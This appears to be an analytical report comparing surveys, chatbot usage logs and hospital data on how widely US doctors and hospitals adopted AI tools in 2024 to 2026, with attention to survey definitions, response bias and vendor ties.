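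NCHS received 805 responses to its first mailing, 546 to two more mailings, and another 374 through the web. A quick online survey tends to miss doctors who answer only a second or third request. Adding an AI question would still raise a problem, because office staff filled in about a fifth of the questionnaires. A practice manager would know whether the clinic has a scribe but might not know that a doctor uses a chatbot on her phone.

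The federal sample also leans more toward small practices than the AMA's. About 69% of the physicians it represents work in practices with ten or fewer doctors, while half of the AMA's respondents are in practices with 26 or more. This is partly because the AMA includes doctors who work only in hospitals. But if small practices use less AI, a federal estimate would probably be lower than the AMA's. The government may not produce one soon, because *Office-based Physician Electronic Health Record Adoption, 2008-2024* is the last formal report on physicians' adoption of EHRs from ONC, the federal health IT office.

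The American Academy of Family Physicians and Rock Health, a firm that invests in digital health, ran a larger survey than most of the companies did. Waldren (2025), in *Survey*, reports that half of 1,267 primary care physicians and other clinicians had used AI for at least one use case at work. They answered between September 18 and November 4, 2024, just before or during the AMA's second wave, in which 48% of doctors named a use case.

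The Academy's survey is the best outside check on how the AMA counts AI use. It used nearly the same definition as the AMA's "explicit use" and got nearly the same result, while the 66% that the AMA publicized for 2024 is 16 points higher. The comparison is imperfect because the Academy surveyed only primary care and included clinicians who aren't doctors. Researchers have still cited the 66% figure. For example, *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, a study of doctors who care for hospital inpatients, cites the AMA's figures to show that use rose from 38% to 66%.

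Academic researchers tend to disclose more about who didn't answer. *Triadic relations in healthcare* reports a survey, conducted between October 2024 and February 2025, that invited all 2,444 people on a list of physicians at a Boston children's hospital. Of the 319 (13%) who completed it, 65% had used generative AI. If the doctors who didn't reply were half as likely to have used it, the share for all 2,444 would be 37%. That calculation requires the response rate, which the AMA, Doximity and Elation did not publish.

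Surveys of physicians can have low response rates even when researchers work hard to recruit participants. For *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence*, researchers emailed every member of the specialty's national college, sent several reminders and promoted the survey at a conference with about 6,000 attendees, but only 2% of the members were included in the results.

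The British survey recruited doctors differently. *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* added its questions to a monthly "omnibus" survey, which typically covers several unrelated subjects and closes at about 1,000 responses. Interest in AI is less likely to affect who takes part in such a survey. Of 1,005 general practitioners, 25% used generative AI in clinical practice. This method may partly explain the lower figure, but Britain's health system and the narrow definition probably matter too.

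The academic surveys deserve more trust than the company surveys because their authors disclose more and have less financial interest in the results. But the Boston, British and emergency medicine surveys all ended by February 2025, so they can't be used to check what the AMA found a year later.

### Why the results differ

The table lists the surveys by date, with the AMA's explicit-use figures for comparison. It also includes athenahealth's poll, which asked doctors about their organizations. The sample sizes for Doximity's two periods and for Wolters Kluwer's doctors are estimates.

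| Survey | Who answered | When | What counted as use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waldren | 1,267 US primary care clinicians | September to November 2024 | Used AI for at least one use case at work | 50% |
| AMA | 1,183 US physicians | November 2024 | Named at least one of 15 use cases | 48% |
| *Triadic relations in healthcare* | 319 physicians at one Boston hospital | October 2024 to February 2025 | Had used generative AI | 65% |
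| *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* | 1,005 UK general practitioners | January 2025 | Used generative AI in clinical practice | 25% |
| athenahealth | 1,001 US physicians | January 2025 | Said their organization used AI | 33% |
| Doximity | About 1,800 members in 15 specialties | March to April 2025 | Currently using AI in practice | 47% (daily: 30%) |
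| Doximity | About 1,400 members in 15 specialties | November 2025 to January 2026 | Currently using AI in practice | 63% (daily: 47%) |
| AMA | 1,342 US physicians | January to February 2026 | Named at least one of 17 use cases | 72% |
| Wolters Kluwer | About 180 doctors | March 2026 | Used generative AI at work | Daily: 52%; at least weekly: 74%; ever: 88% |
| Pennic, on Elation Health | 120 clinicians who already use AI | September to October 2026 | How often they use AI | Daily: 75%; at least weekly: 92% |
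| Vaidya, on Doximity | US physicians | Published November 2026 | Used AI daily | More than 50% |
| epocrates | 519 clinicians | Not given | Used AI at work | About 70% |

The share of doctors counted as AI users depends heavily on how often they must use it to qualify. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, 52% of doctors used AI daily and 88% used it at all. Results are much closer when surveys use the same definition. Daily use among all respondents was 47% in Doximity's winter survey and 52% in Wolters Kluwer's survey shortly afterwards, a difference within the margin of error. Wolters Kluwer found that 74% used AI at least weekly, and *The uneasy truce between physicians and AI in 2026* (Becker's ASC, 2026) reports 66% in Doximity's pay survey.

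Some organizations counted a broader set of tools or tasks. In the Boston survey, the most common use of generative AI was writing emails, at 56%. A doctor who uses ChatGPT only to write to colleagues would count as a user there, but no option on the AMA's list clearly covers that use. However, a risk score that runs inside the EHR could count in the AMA's survey but not in one about generative AI. The athenahealth poll asked about organizations' use of AI, so a doctor with her own chatbot might correctly answer that her organization uses none.

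The way the companies recruited respondents probably raised most of their figures. Doximity and Elation surveyed people who already use their software, who may be more comfortable with new technology than the average doctor. Elation then excluded respondents who didn't use AI.

The month a survey was taken also matters, because use was growing fast. Doximity's figure rose by 16 points in about eight and a half months, or nearly two points a month. At that rate, two perfectly accurate surveys taken half a year apart could differ by more than ten points.

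### Doximity's 63% and the AMA's 72%

Doximity finished its second round of questions in January 2026, the month the AMA began its third wave. Their results differ by nine points. If both samples were random, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about three and a half points.

Timing accounts for some of the gap. If Doximity's answers came in evenly over the three months, their midpoint was in mid-December, almost six weeks before the AMA's. At nearly two percentage points a month, use would have grown by two or three points in between, which leaves a gap of six or seven points.

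The mix of specialties should have made Doximity's figure higher than the AMA's. Its 15 specialties include only one surgical field, urology, and exclude emergency medicine, radiology and anesthesiology. Surgical and hospital-based specialists made up a third of the AMA's sample. Becker's ASC reports that regular use of AI is highest among nonsurgical specialists, so including more surgeons would probably have lowered Doximity's 63%.

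Gender can't explain much of the difference either. Among Doximity's respondents, 57% of men and 49% of women used AI. Even if the share of men had been 20 points higher in the AMA's sample than in Doximity's, that would have added less than two points to the AMA's result.

The most likely explanation for most of the remaining gap is how the two surveys asked about AI use. Doximity asked doctors whether they use AI and left them to decide what counted, while the AMA gave doctors a list of 17 tasks. A pediatrician whose only AI tool translates leaflets into Spanish might think of it as translation software and answer "no" to Doximity, but tick "translation services" on the AMA's list.

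The results for single tasks support this explanation. In the AMA's survey, 39% of doctors used AI for research summaries, and in Doximity's, 35% used it for literature search. Allowing for timing, the surveys seem to find similar shares of doctors using AI for the most recognizable task, so the AMA's higher total may come from doctors who use AI only for something less obvious.

The AMA's respondents may also have been keener on AI than Doximity's, so this isn't proof. To find out, researchers could randomly give half of a sample the single question and the other half the list. Any large difference between the halves would then come from the question.

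Doximity's result should be compared with the 72%, not the 81%. Doximity reported that 63% of doctors were using AI, 31% were interested but not using it, and 5% were not interested. These add up to 99%, so almost no doctors were counted as unsure. A doctor who didn't know what AI her practice had would probably have chosen one of the last two answers.

### Clear workplace rules are rare

Doximity also asked its members about AI rules at work. In the March report, 47% of physicians said their institution's process for making decisions about AI was "still evolving". Only 8% said that the process was clear and that they understood the policies and guidelines. According to *Daily AI Use Exposes Hospital Policy Deficit* (Yesil, 2026), 28% reported clear institutional policies in the November survey.

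The increase from 8% to 28% may exaggerate the improvement. The 8% includes answers from as early as March 2025, and it counts only doctors who both found the process clear and understood the rules. If the November question asked only whether policies were clear, more doctors could have agreed without any change at their hospitals.

Some physicians outside the 28% may have a policy that they find confusing or have never read, and a doctor who owns a solo practice has no institution to write one. Still, even the higher figure is low when more than half of physicians use AI every day.

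British general practitioners reported a similar gap in early 2025. Only 3% said their employer had prohibited generative AI, but 85% said their employer hadn't encouraged it and 95% had no professional training in it. Most seem to have decided for themselves whether to use it.

Yesil argues that without formal rules, individual doctors become the only protection against AI's mistakes. In the November survey, three in four physicians had caught an error in AI output. That share is hard to read as a measure of accuracy because it depends on how much doctors use AI and how carefully they check its output.

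### Where the surveys agree

Use of AI rose in every survey that an organization repeated. The AMA, Doximity, Wolters Kluwer and Elation asked different questions of different samples, so a change in one questionnaire can't explain all four increases. The rate of growth is much less certain than its direction.

Most doctors who use AI use it daily. The share of users who did so was 74% in Doximity's winter survey, 75% in Elation's, and about 59% (52 ÷ 88) in Wolters Kluwer's. The Wolters Kluwer share is lower partly because its users include people who use AI only a few times a year.

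Reading and searching the medical literature is among the most common uses of AI in the AMA's, Doximity's and Wolters Kluwer's surveys. Wolters Kluwer found that 54% of doctors use AI to summarize literature or analyze data, and 44% use AI scribes. Both figures are well above Doximity's, perhaps because Wolters Kluwer's survey was later, had a small sample or reached a different mix of doctors.

Many clinicians worry about AI's accuracy, including those who use it. Accuracy was the concern physicians named most often in Doximity's survey, at 71%, and it ranked first in all 15 specialties. In Elation's survey, 67% of clinicians rated accuracy and liability a top concern. epocrates found that 82% of clinicians, and 89% of those who use AI, considered lack of trust a problem. If seven in ten use AI, the share among non-users is about 66%. Using AI may make doctors more aware of its mistakes,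 or non-users may have other reasons for not using it.

None of these figures shows how much of a doctor's work involves AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot one question each morning counts as a daily user, as does one who uses an AI scribe for 20 visits a day. The questions about overall use also don't distinguish hospital-approved tools from those doctors found themselves.

The surveys can't show whether patients are better off. In Doximity's March report, 69% of AI users said it had improved patient care and outcomes, but this was their impression, not a comparison of patients' health with and without AI. All the figures for use also rely on doctors' own accounts, and none of these organizations reports checking those accounts against software logs.

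## What usage records show

Researchers can use software logs to check what doctors report about their use of AI. The first large-scale study of such logs, published in the medical journal *JAMA* on October 15, 2026, covers about 271 million questions that 952,008 US clinicians asked the reference chatbot OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) puts the number of physicians among them at 556,200, about half of the country's licensed doctors.

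### The study's ties to the company and the AMA

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital led the study, with federal funding. Three authors work for OpenEvidence. The journal is also connected to the company, because the AMA's JAMA Network licenses its content to OpenEvidence. Jeannot (2026), in *OpenEvidence*, lists both ties among the study's limitations. EMARKETER reports that OpenEvidence had already made a similar agreement with *The New England Journal of Medicine*. The company earns money from drug and medical-device advertisements, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

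The AMA owns journals that supply content to a popular product for summarizing research, the task that grew fastest in the AMA's survey. One of those journals then published the main study of the product. These ties are unlikely to have distorted a simple count of users, but the company behind the product owns the usage logs, so outsiders would need its cooperation to repeat the count.

### Who asks, and how often

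To sign up, clinicians must give the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers, so the count of physicians is more reliable than one based on users' own descriptions. Harvard Medical School describes the users as physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, but Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026) notes that they also included pharmacists and members of other professions.

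Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The increase is nearly 2,000-fold mostly because the product had hardly any users at the start. The June figure is more useful, since it means almost three-quarters of the clinicians who had ever asked a question were active that month. Jeannot reports that 90% of users return from one month to the next.

The average number of questions per active user also rose, from 18.0 a month to 39.5, according to *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions* (Yesil, 2026). Multiplying June's active users by that month's average gives about 27.8 million questions, a tenth of the total for two and a half years.

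Over the whole period, physicians averaged 37.1 questions per active month, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants averaged 44.5. For a doctor who works 20 days a month, 37 questions is just under two a day. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) describes a study from around 2000 in which researchers watched 103 family physicians for two half-days each and noted 1,101 questions, or about 11 per doctor. The doctors looked for answers to about four of the 11, and they used a computer only ten times in the whole study. If doctors today have about as many questions, the average user takes only a minority of them to OpenEvidence.

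Younger doctors ask the most questions per person. The researchers divided each group's share of use by its share of the workforce, so a group that makes up 10% of doctors and accounts for 20% of use would have a ratio of 2. The ratio was 2.54 for physicians within ten years of graduation and 1.84 for residents and fellows. The 2.54 ratio must mainly reflect how many questions young doctors ask, not how many of them have tried the product. About half of all doctors have tried it, so if young doctors were 2.54 times as likely to have done so, more than 100% of them would have tried it.

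The ratio varied by specialty, from 2.00 in oncology and hematology to 0.23 in ophthalmology. Internal medicine and family medicine were near the top, while radiology and orthopedics were near the bottom at about 0.24. Much of the AI that radiologists use reads images and would never appear in a chatbot's logs, so their low ratio doesn't show that they avoid AI.

### How many of the country's doctors use it

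The share of US physicians in the OpenEvidence figures depends on which doctors are counted in the total. The state medical boards' 2024 census counted nearly 1.1 million licensed physicians, some of whom no longer practice. The AAMC's count of about 950,000 active physicians is older and may leave out residents, whom the OpenEvidence figures include.

| | Physicians | Share of 1.1 million licensed | Share of 950,000 active |
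|---|---|---|---|
| Asked at least one question, January 2024 to June 2026 | 556,200 | 51% | 59% |
| Active in June 2026 (estimate) | About 411,000 | 37% | 43% |

The June estimate assumes that physicians were as likely as other users to be active that month, but they may have been more likely. According to Gesund.at, physicians asked 172.1 million of the questions. At 37.1 questions per active month, that is about 4.6 million active months. Other users asked about 99 million questions at no more than 44.5 per active month, which is at least 2.2 million active months. Physicians are 58% of users but could therefore account for up to two-thirds of active months. If they also made up two-thirds of the users active in June, about 475,000 physicians were active that month, or 43% of those with a license.

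A monthly active user usually means anyone who used a product at least once in the month. If the researchers followed that convention, a doctor who asked one question in June counts the same as one who asked 200. The average doesn't show how evenly use was spread, since ten doctors would average 37 questions whether each asked about 37 or nine asked five each and the tenth asked 325.

These numbers are lower than some claims about the product. A *Boing Boing* headline puts the figure at two-thirds of US doctors, which is more than the share who had ever asked OpenEvidence a question by June. The systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* cites the company's report that over 40% of US physicians, about 400,000, consult it every day. Between 411,000 and 475,000 physicians were active in June, so nearly all of them would have had to use it daily for that to be true,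 which is hard to believe of any reference tool.

### What they ask about

The researchers used a large language model to label the purpose and topic of 38.8 million of the 271 million questions put to OpenEvidence, about one in seven. The model classed 51.9% as clinical decision-making, including 33.1% on treatment and management and 13.9% on diagnosis. Another 14.1% were requests for drug information. According to Common Sense Family Doctor, doctors also used OpenEvidence to find studies and guidelines, write insurance appeals and prepare teaching materials.

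With so many questions, chance hardly affects these percentages if the sample was representative. Labeling errors are a bigger worry. For example, a doctor might ask whether an antidepressant could explain an elderly patient's low sodium. That question is about a diagnosis, a drug and probably a change of treatment, and which percentage goes up depends on the label the model assigns.

The share of questions counted as clinical decisions depends most on how drug questions are classified. Treatment, diagnosis and drug information add up to 61.1% of questions, so at least some drug questions must fall outside the 51.9% counted as clinical decisions. If all of them do, about two-thirds of questions concern either a clinical decision or a drug. In May, Anupam Jena, the study's corresponding author, who was then working through 90 million questions, put the share of clinical decisions at about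 60%, Boing Boing reported. The published share may be lower because drug questions were classified differently, or because he was looking at a different set of questions.

Gesund.at takes the results as evidence against the common assumption that doctors use AI mainly for diagnosis. That holds for this chatbot, but the study didn't cover software that reads scans or heart tracings. Questions to the chatbot about diagnosis still aren't rare. If the percentages apply to the average physician, she asks about five questions on diagnosis and 12 on treatment in an active month. In the AMA's survey, only 17% of doctors said they use AI for assistive diagnosis. Some OpenEvidence users may ask about diagnoses every week but have ticked only research summaries in the survey.

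Many questions fall outside the doctor's own specialty. Yesil says the share ranges from 35% among oncologists to 88% among emergency physicians, and 70% of surgeons' questions were on nonsurgical topics. Jena said doctors often use AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise".

This fairly describes a surgeon asking how to adjust a patient's insulin before an operation. It fits emergency physicians less well, because most of the problems they treat also fall under another specialty. A question about chest pain could count as cardiology and one about a broken wrist as orthopedics, yet both are everyday emergency medicine. The 88% probably reflects how researchers sort topics more than it reflects doctors working beyond their training. Nonalgorithmic points out, though, that when a topic really is unfamiliar, a doctor has the most to gain from an answer and is least able to notice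 that it's wrong.

### How the logs compare with the AMA's survey

The AMA found that 39% of doctors use AI for research summaries, and between 37% and 43% of licensed physicians used OpenEvidence in June. The figures match partly by luck, because the AMA finished its survey on February 2, almost five months before the logs end, and the number of OpenEvidence users was probably growing in between. If it grew by 5% a month, for example, between 29% and 34% of licensed physicians would have used OpenEvidence in January, or between 34% and 39% of the smaller number of active physicians.

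The two figures also measure different behavior. The AMA asked which uses doctors "currently incorporate" into their practice, which suggests a habit, but a doctor can count as a monthly active user after asking OpenEvidence one question. The AMA's 39% should include doctors who use any AI tool for research summaries, including ChatGPT, while the logs cover only OpenEvidence. A doctor who only looks up doses on OpenEvidence might not consider that summarizing research.

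Even with these differences, the logs make it unlikely that the 39% is far too high. They also show that at least half of licensed physicians had put a question to an AI tool by June 2026, because that many had used OpenEvidence. No survey can establish this as firmly, since its result depends on who replies. The logs have no such non-response bias because they record every physician who asks a question, including those who ignore surveys.

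Logs also measure frequency and timing better than surveys do. Few doctors could say how many questions they asked a chatbot in March, but the company has a record of each question and its date. The researchers could therefore follow the same users from month to month, which the AMA can't do because it surveys a new group of doctors in each wave.

The AMA's results for overall AI use are harder to check against usage records, because OpenEvidence's logs don't show how many other doctors have an AI scribe or a chart-summary tool.

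### What the logs leave out

The Miami Herald names Doximity, OpenAI's ChatGPT for Clinicians and UpToDate, which now has a chatbot, as rivals to OpenEvidence. The scribe company Abridge is also adding tools to support clinical decisions.

An experiment with 101 physicians suggests how much AI use is absent from a single product's logs. In one arm, physicians could choose any tool while working through clinical cases. They used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of their responses and all other external AI tools combined in 19.8%, according to a press release from OpenEvidence (2026), which presents the result as a victory over every other chatbot combined. If few responses used both, the logs of OpenEvidence, the most popular tool, would have omitted nearly half of the responses in which these physicians used external AI.

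The logs also don't show what a doctor did after reading an answer. She may have changed a prescription, or found that the answer matched her existing plan. Common Sense Family Doctor describes a 2025 evaluation on five primary care cases in which OpenEvidence's answers generally reinforced the physicians' plans. If that is typical, doctors could be asking many questions but changing few decisions, though five cases are too few to tell.

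The *JAMA* study also did not measure whether the answers were correct. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (Gerhards, 2026) describes a University of Wisconsin study of OpenEvidence's answers about medications. The errors it found included a dangerously high dose and misread research. If 14.1% of all physicians' questions were about drugs, physicians asked about 24 million drug questions. An error rate of one in a thousand would then produce about 24,000 wrong answers, though doctors might catch many of them.

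Jeannot notes that most published evaluations of such tools test diagnosis or exam questions, so researchers know least about the tools' reliability on treatment and doses, the subjects doctors ask about most. The editorial that *JAMA* published with the study warns that even an article the chatbot cites correctly may not apply to the patient.

To find out what happened to patients, researchers would have to link doctors' questions to medical records and compare similar patients whose doctors did and didn't consult the chatbot. Doctors probably ask more often about difficult cases, so a simple comparison could make the chatbot look harmful even if it helped.

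### Logs from inside the medical record

Hospitals can count the use of AI tools that run within their own EHR. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) reports such a count for an assistant at a European university hospital. The assistant answers questions using the patient's chart, the hospital's documents and the medical literature.

The hospital first tried the assistant with 28 physicians for a month. The physicians had 482 conversations with it, about 17 each, and 64% of them used it daily. Summarizing, finding information and drafting notes made up over 70% of use. The hospital then opened the assistant to everyone. Over five months, 1,028 users had 14,910 conversations, and more than half of clinicians used it at least weekly.

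That is about 14.5 conversations per user in five months, or three a month, compared with 17 a month in the pilot. The real drop was probably smaller, because some users must have joined late. Still, a hospital that planned for the pilot's rate would have greatly overestimated use. Doctors in a small trial of a new tool are often the ones most interested in it.

EHR logs can also record how long doctors spend writing notes before and after they start using an AI scribe. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study of these changes at several sites. Unlike OpenEvidence's logs, a hospital's records contain the patient's later tests, prescriptions and admissions, so researchers could use them to study what happened after a doctor's question.

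## How far US hospitals have adopted generative AI

In 2025, 77% of US hospitals used generative AI and 73% used AI scribes, according to the American Hospital Association's annual information technology survey, which asks hospitals what they have installed. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analyzed answers from 2,203 acute care hospitals. It found that 69% used predictive AI, such as a score for a patient's risk of sepsis, and 81% used AI of some kind. The AMA's headline figure for physicians is also 81%, but this is a coincidence.

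The hospital survey is the best national evidence on access. The association sends it to each hospital's chief executive and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT fill it in. Between April and October 2025, 55% of acute care hospitals responded, and the researchers weighted the answers by traits such as size, ownership and region. Weighting can't fully correct the results if hospitals using AI were more likely to respond, but the high response rate limits this bias. If only 60% of the hospitals that didn't respond used generative AI, the national figure would still be about 69%.

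A hospital counts as a user whether a single clinic is trying out an AI scribe or every doctor has one. A 20-bed rural hospital counts as much as a 1,000-bed one.

### How much adoption grew in a year

Richwine and colleagues describe the 77% as more than double the 2024 figure for generative AI, which was 32%. But the 2024 survey asked only about generative AI integrated with the EHR, as *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) explains. The 2025 survey also asked about tools that run separately.

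| Hospitals using | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI integrated with the EHR | 31.5% | 61% |
| Any generative AI | Not asked | 77% |
| Predictive AI integrated with the EHR | 68.5% | 57% |

Measured the same way in both years, use of generative AI slightly less than doubled, from 31.5% to 61%.

In 2024, 31.5% of hospitals were using integrated generative AI and another 24.7% planned to within a year, a total of 56%. The comparable figure for 2025 is only five points higher, though Richwine and colleagues write that adoption "far exceeded" the earlier projection. Hospitals did roughly as they had planned, while doctors in the AMA's survey fell well short of their own forecasts for most tasks.

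The apparent fall in predictive AI suggests that the two years' figures are not fully comparable. If the fall were real, about one in six hospitals with integrated predictive AI would have given it up, which is hard to believe. More likely, hospitals with loosely connected tools answered "yes" in 2024, when there was only one question, but chose the new question about separate tools in 2025. If the same happened with generative AI, the 61% understates its growth. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept its AI questions in the 2026 questionnaire, so the next results may be easier to compare.

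### What hospitals have and what doctors use

Hospitals that reported at least one use of AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses listed. The table pairs some of the 16 with the closest use cases in the AMA's survey.

| Use | Hospitals, 2025 | Doctors, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | 73% | 28% (billing codes, charts or visit notes) |
| Suggested billing codes | 45% | Same 28% |
| Drafted replies to portal messages | 42% | 19% |
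| Discharge summaries | 34% | 30% (discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes) |
| Chart summaries | 33% for nurses changing shifts, 26% for patients arriving from elsewhere | 28% |
| Help with reading medical images | 55% | 17% (assistive diagnosis) |

The columns can differ widely even if doctors aren't rejecting the tools, because many doctors don't work in hospitals, and only some of those who do read scans. A hospital may also buy far fewer licenses than it has doctors. But the gap for scribes is so wide that most doctors probably weren't using one in early 2026, even though most hospitals had one.

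Epic's customer records give a lower figure for scribes. Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, found that 62.6% of the 2,784 hospitals using Epic's EHR had adopted a scribe by June 2025. If a health system had installed a scribe or was still installing one, they counted all of its hospitals as adopters. Counting whole systems and including unfinished installations both raise the figure, so it is surprising that it is below 73%, especially since hospitals with Epic are more likely than others to use AI.

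Part of the difference may come from which hospitals and products Yang and Graetz counted. They began with all hospitals enrolled in Medicare, a broader group than acute care hospitals, and counted only scribes listed in Epic's marketplace for outside software. Their result suggests the true share could be somewhat lower than 73%, but it doesn't prove that figure wrong.

The term "generative AI" can confuse survey respondents. Becker's Hospital Review's *Where healthcare is really using AI in 2025* describes a survey by the research firm KLAS in which 79% of organizations used ambient speech technology for clinical notes, but only 22% reported using generative AI, a category that included ChatGPT and Copilot. Ambient note-taking tools are generative AI too, so many respondents must have taken the term to mean general-purpose chatbots.

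### Which hospitals have it

The 2024 survey gives the clearest breakdown by type of hospital. Its generative AI figures come from Everson and colleagues, and the predictive AI figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health IT office. Both columns cover only AI integrated with the EHR.

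| Type of hospital | Generative AI, 2024 | Predictive AI, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Small (under 100 beds) | 26.8% | 59% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 42.4% | 96% |
| Nonprofit | 41.1% | 80% |
| Government-owned | 16.9% | 44% |
| For-profit | 6.5% | 69% |
| Urban | 35.5% | 81% |
| Rural | 25.4% | 56% |
| Part of a multihospital system | 38.5% | 86% |
| Independent | 16.3% | 37% |
| Uses Epic | 48.8% | 90% |
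| Uses another EHR | About 13% | 50% |

These traits overlap, since a rural hospital is more likely to be small and independent. Richwine and colleagues therefore estimated how much each trait mattered in 2025 when the others were equal. Having Epic raised the likelihood of using generative AI by 20 percentage points, belonging to a system by 16, having an operating margin in the top fifth by 11, and being large instead of small by 9. Nonprofit hospitals were 5 points more likely to use it than government-owned ones.

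Rural location made no clear difference to adoption once hospitals' other traits were accounted for. But rural hospitals that are small, independent and short of money are still less likely to use AI because of those traits.

For-profit hospitals seem to have caught up quickly. In 2024, 6.5% used integrated generative AI and 51.4% planned to do so within a year. By 2025, they were about as likely to use generative AI as similar government-owned hospitals. A chain can make one decision for dozens of hospitals, and Chang and colleagues attribute some of the large changes in their data to system-level decisions.

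Epic's lead probably comes partly from features built into its software. Among hospitals that use AI to draft portal messages, 77% rely only on their EHR company's tool. But among all hospitals with generative AI, 85% use a product from an outside company and 61% use one from their EHR company. Hospitals that choose Epic may also differ from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

### The executive surveys

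Some coverage presents the AMA's 81% figure alongside two surveys of executives. Garewal (2026) cites both surveys in *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* and concludes that institutional adoption "has followed the same curve".

The market research firm Eliciting Insights surveyed executives from 120 health systems. Garewal reports that 75% have at least one AI tool or plan to get one. But Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* and Asser's *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems* (2026) report that 75% are using one now, up from 59% in 2025. If the 75% includes plans, current use could be as low as 68%, the share with AI for clinical notes, provided that figure covers only tools in use. With 120 systems, the margin of error is about eight points even for a random sample, so the survey can't reliably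 distinguish 68% from 75%.

Both articles report 62% growth in the use of AI for clinical notes, which means it rose from about 42% of systems to 68%. The use of AI to draft replies to patients grew by 80%, from about 20% to 36%.

The second survey shows much more clearly how a broad definition inflates adoption figures. The Healthcare Financial Management Association surveyed 519 finance and billing leaders in April 2025. AKASA's *Health Systems See Promise in Generative AI for Documentation and Revenue Cycle* (2025) reports that 80% of health systems are "exploring, piloting, or implementing" generative AI for billing. AKASA commissioned the survey and sells that kind of software.

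Fierce Healthcare's *Adoption of AI for hospital RCM surges, but cost, operational constraints slow progress* breaks down the 80% figure. About 40% were piloting or implementing a tool, and 39% were exploring their options, which could involve as little as watching a sales demonstration. Adoption was therefore no more than half the headline figure, even counting pilots. Among larger systems, 64% were piloting or implementing a tool, compared with about 20% of those with revenues between $500 million and $1 billion.

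Other surveys support the 40% figure much better than the 80% figure. Garewal cites a later survey, also involving the finance association, in which 37% of health systems used generative AI for billing. In the hospital association's 2025 survey, 45% of hospitals used generative AI to suggest billing codes and 30% used it to write requests for prior authorization.

The rise from 58% in 2023 to 80% is 22 percentage points. Garewal calls it a "38-point jump", but 38% is the relative increase. The comparison itself is doubtful, because Fierce Healthcare describes the 58% as systems that were only considering the technology.

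Hospitals use predictive AI for billing too, for example to estimate how likely a patient is to pay. Chang and colleagues report that among hospitals with predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from 36% in 2023 to 61% in 2024. That 61% is equivalent to about 43% of all hospitals. In 2025, 53% of all hospitals used it for billing, so use was still growing, even though the published percentage fell from 61% to 53% because the 2025 figure covers all hospitals.

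Researchers can also blur the distinction between pilots and routine use. *Adoption of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Poon, Lemak and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 43 health systems in autumn 2024 and found that all of them were developing, piloting or deploying AI scribes. Yang and Graetz later described all 43 as "using" them.

Deloitte found that about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in select areas and 2% ran it across the whole organization, HIT Consultant reports.

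### Two rollouts

McLeod Health, a nonprofit system with seven hospitals and more than 1,200 clinicians in the Carolinas, spent nearly a year choosing and testing an AI scribe. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI in a Nonacademic Health System* (Frost, Collier and colleagues, 2026) describes the process.

1. In February 2024, McLeod looked through two industry directories and dropped vendors with doubtful security, finances or capacity to grow. Four remained.
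2. Three doctors then acted out 15 visits with staff playing the patients, while the vendors' software recorded them. The scripts included interruptions, strong accents and relatives who contradicted the patient. Vendors had to hand over the notes without editing them, and 25 evaluators ranked the notes without knowing which product had written them.
3. The top two vendors showed how their products worked inside Epic. About 30 doctors watched, and those who saw both demonstrations voted. McLeod's IT staff separately checked data safety and reached the same choice.
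4. In October 2024, McLeod began a 90-day pilot with 500 licenses, and in January 2025 it launched the scribe across the system.

The blinded ranking guarded well against salesmanship. The pilot was less representative because McLeod limited it to doctors who ranked in the top 30% for documentation efficiency and didn't already have human scribes. The analysis of time spent on notes covered only 23 clinicians.

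After the launch, 81% of clinicians had adopted the scribe. In the pilot, adoption meant finishing onboarding and generating notes at 30 days and again a few weeks later. If McLeod kept that definition, a doctor who used the scribe for one patient in ten could count as having adopted it.

McLeod tracked billing, time spent on notes, and patient and clinician satisfaction. Frost and colleagues don't list note accuracy among the indicators for the period after the simulation, though errors may be more likely once doctors are busy and nobody is ranking the results.

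McLeod paid no usage fees during the pilot. The paper projects extra revenue of $2,629 per clinician per month from more visits and a shift toward billing codes that pay more. Leaders had told doctors to use the time saved to cut after-hours work instead of seeing more patients, but visits by established patients rose by 8.5%. Insurers and patients pay the extra revenue, whether or not the new codes are more accurate.

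Methodist Health System in Omaha started with billing. It has worked with AKASA since 2019, first to check the status of insurance claims, which staff had done on insurers' websites. It later added a tool that reviews billing codes before a claim goes out, and it is now looking at pre-authorization. The partnership began before today's generative AI, so the early results are of little use for judging newer tools.

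Estimates of the labor saved at Methodist differ. According to Fierce Healthcare, AKASA reported in a case study that the software did the claim-status work of nearly 14 full-time employees, while Methodist's finance chief said it freed the time of eight. AKASA also says the software saved 5,559 hours in eight months, or about four full-time jobs at 40 hours a week. These figures may cover different periods or tasks, but a hospital deciding how much it can afford to pay would need to know which one is right.

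Published accounts of rollouts also skew toward successes. The American Hospital Association's *6 Health Systems Enhancing Care Delivery with Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) features providers that "have achieved tangible improvements", so a hospital that stopped using an AI scribe wouldn't appear there.

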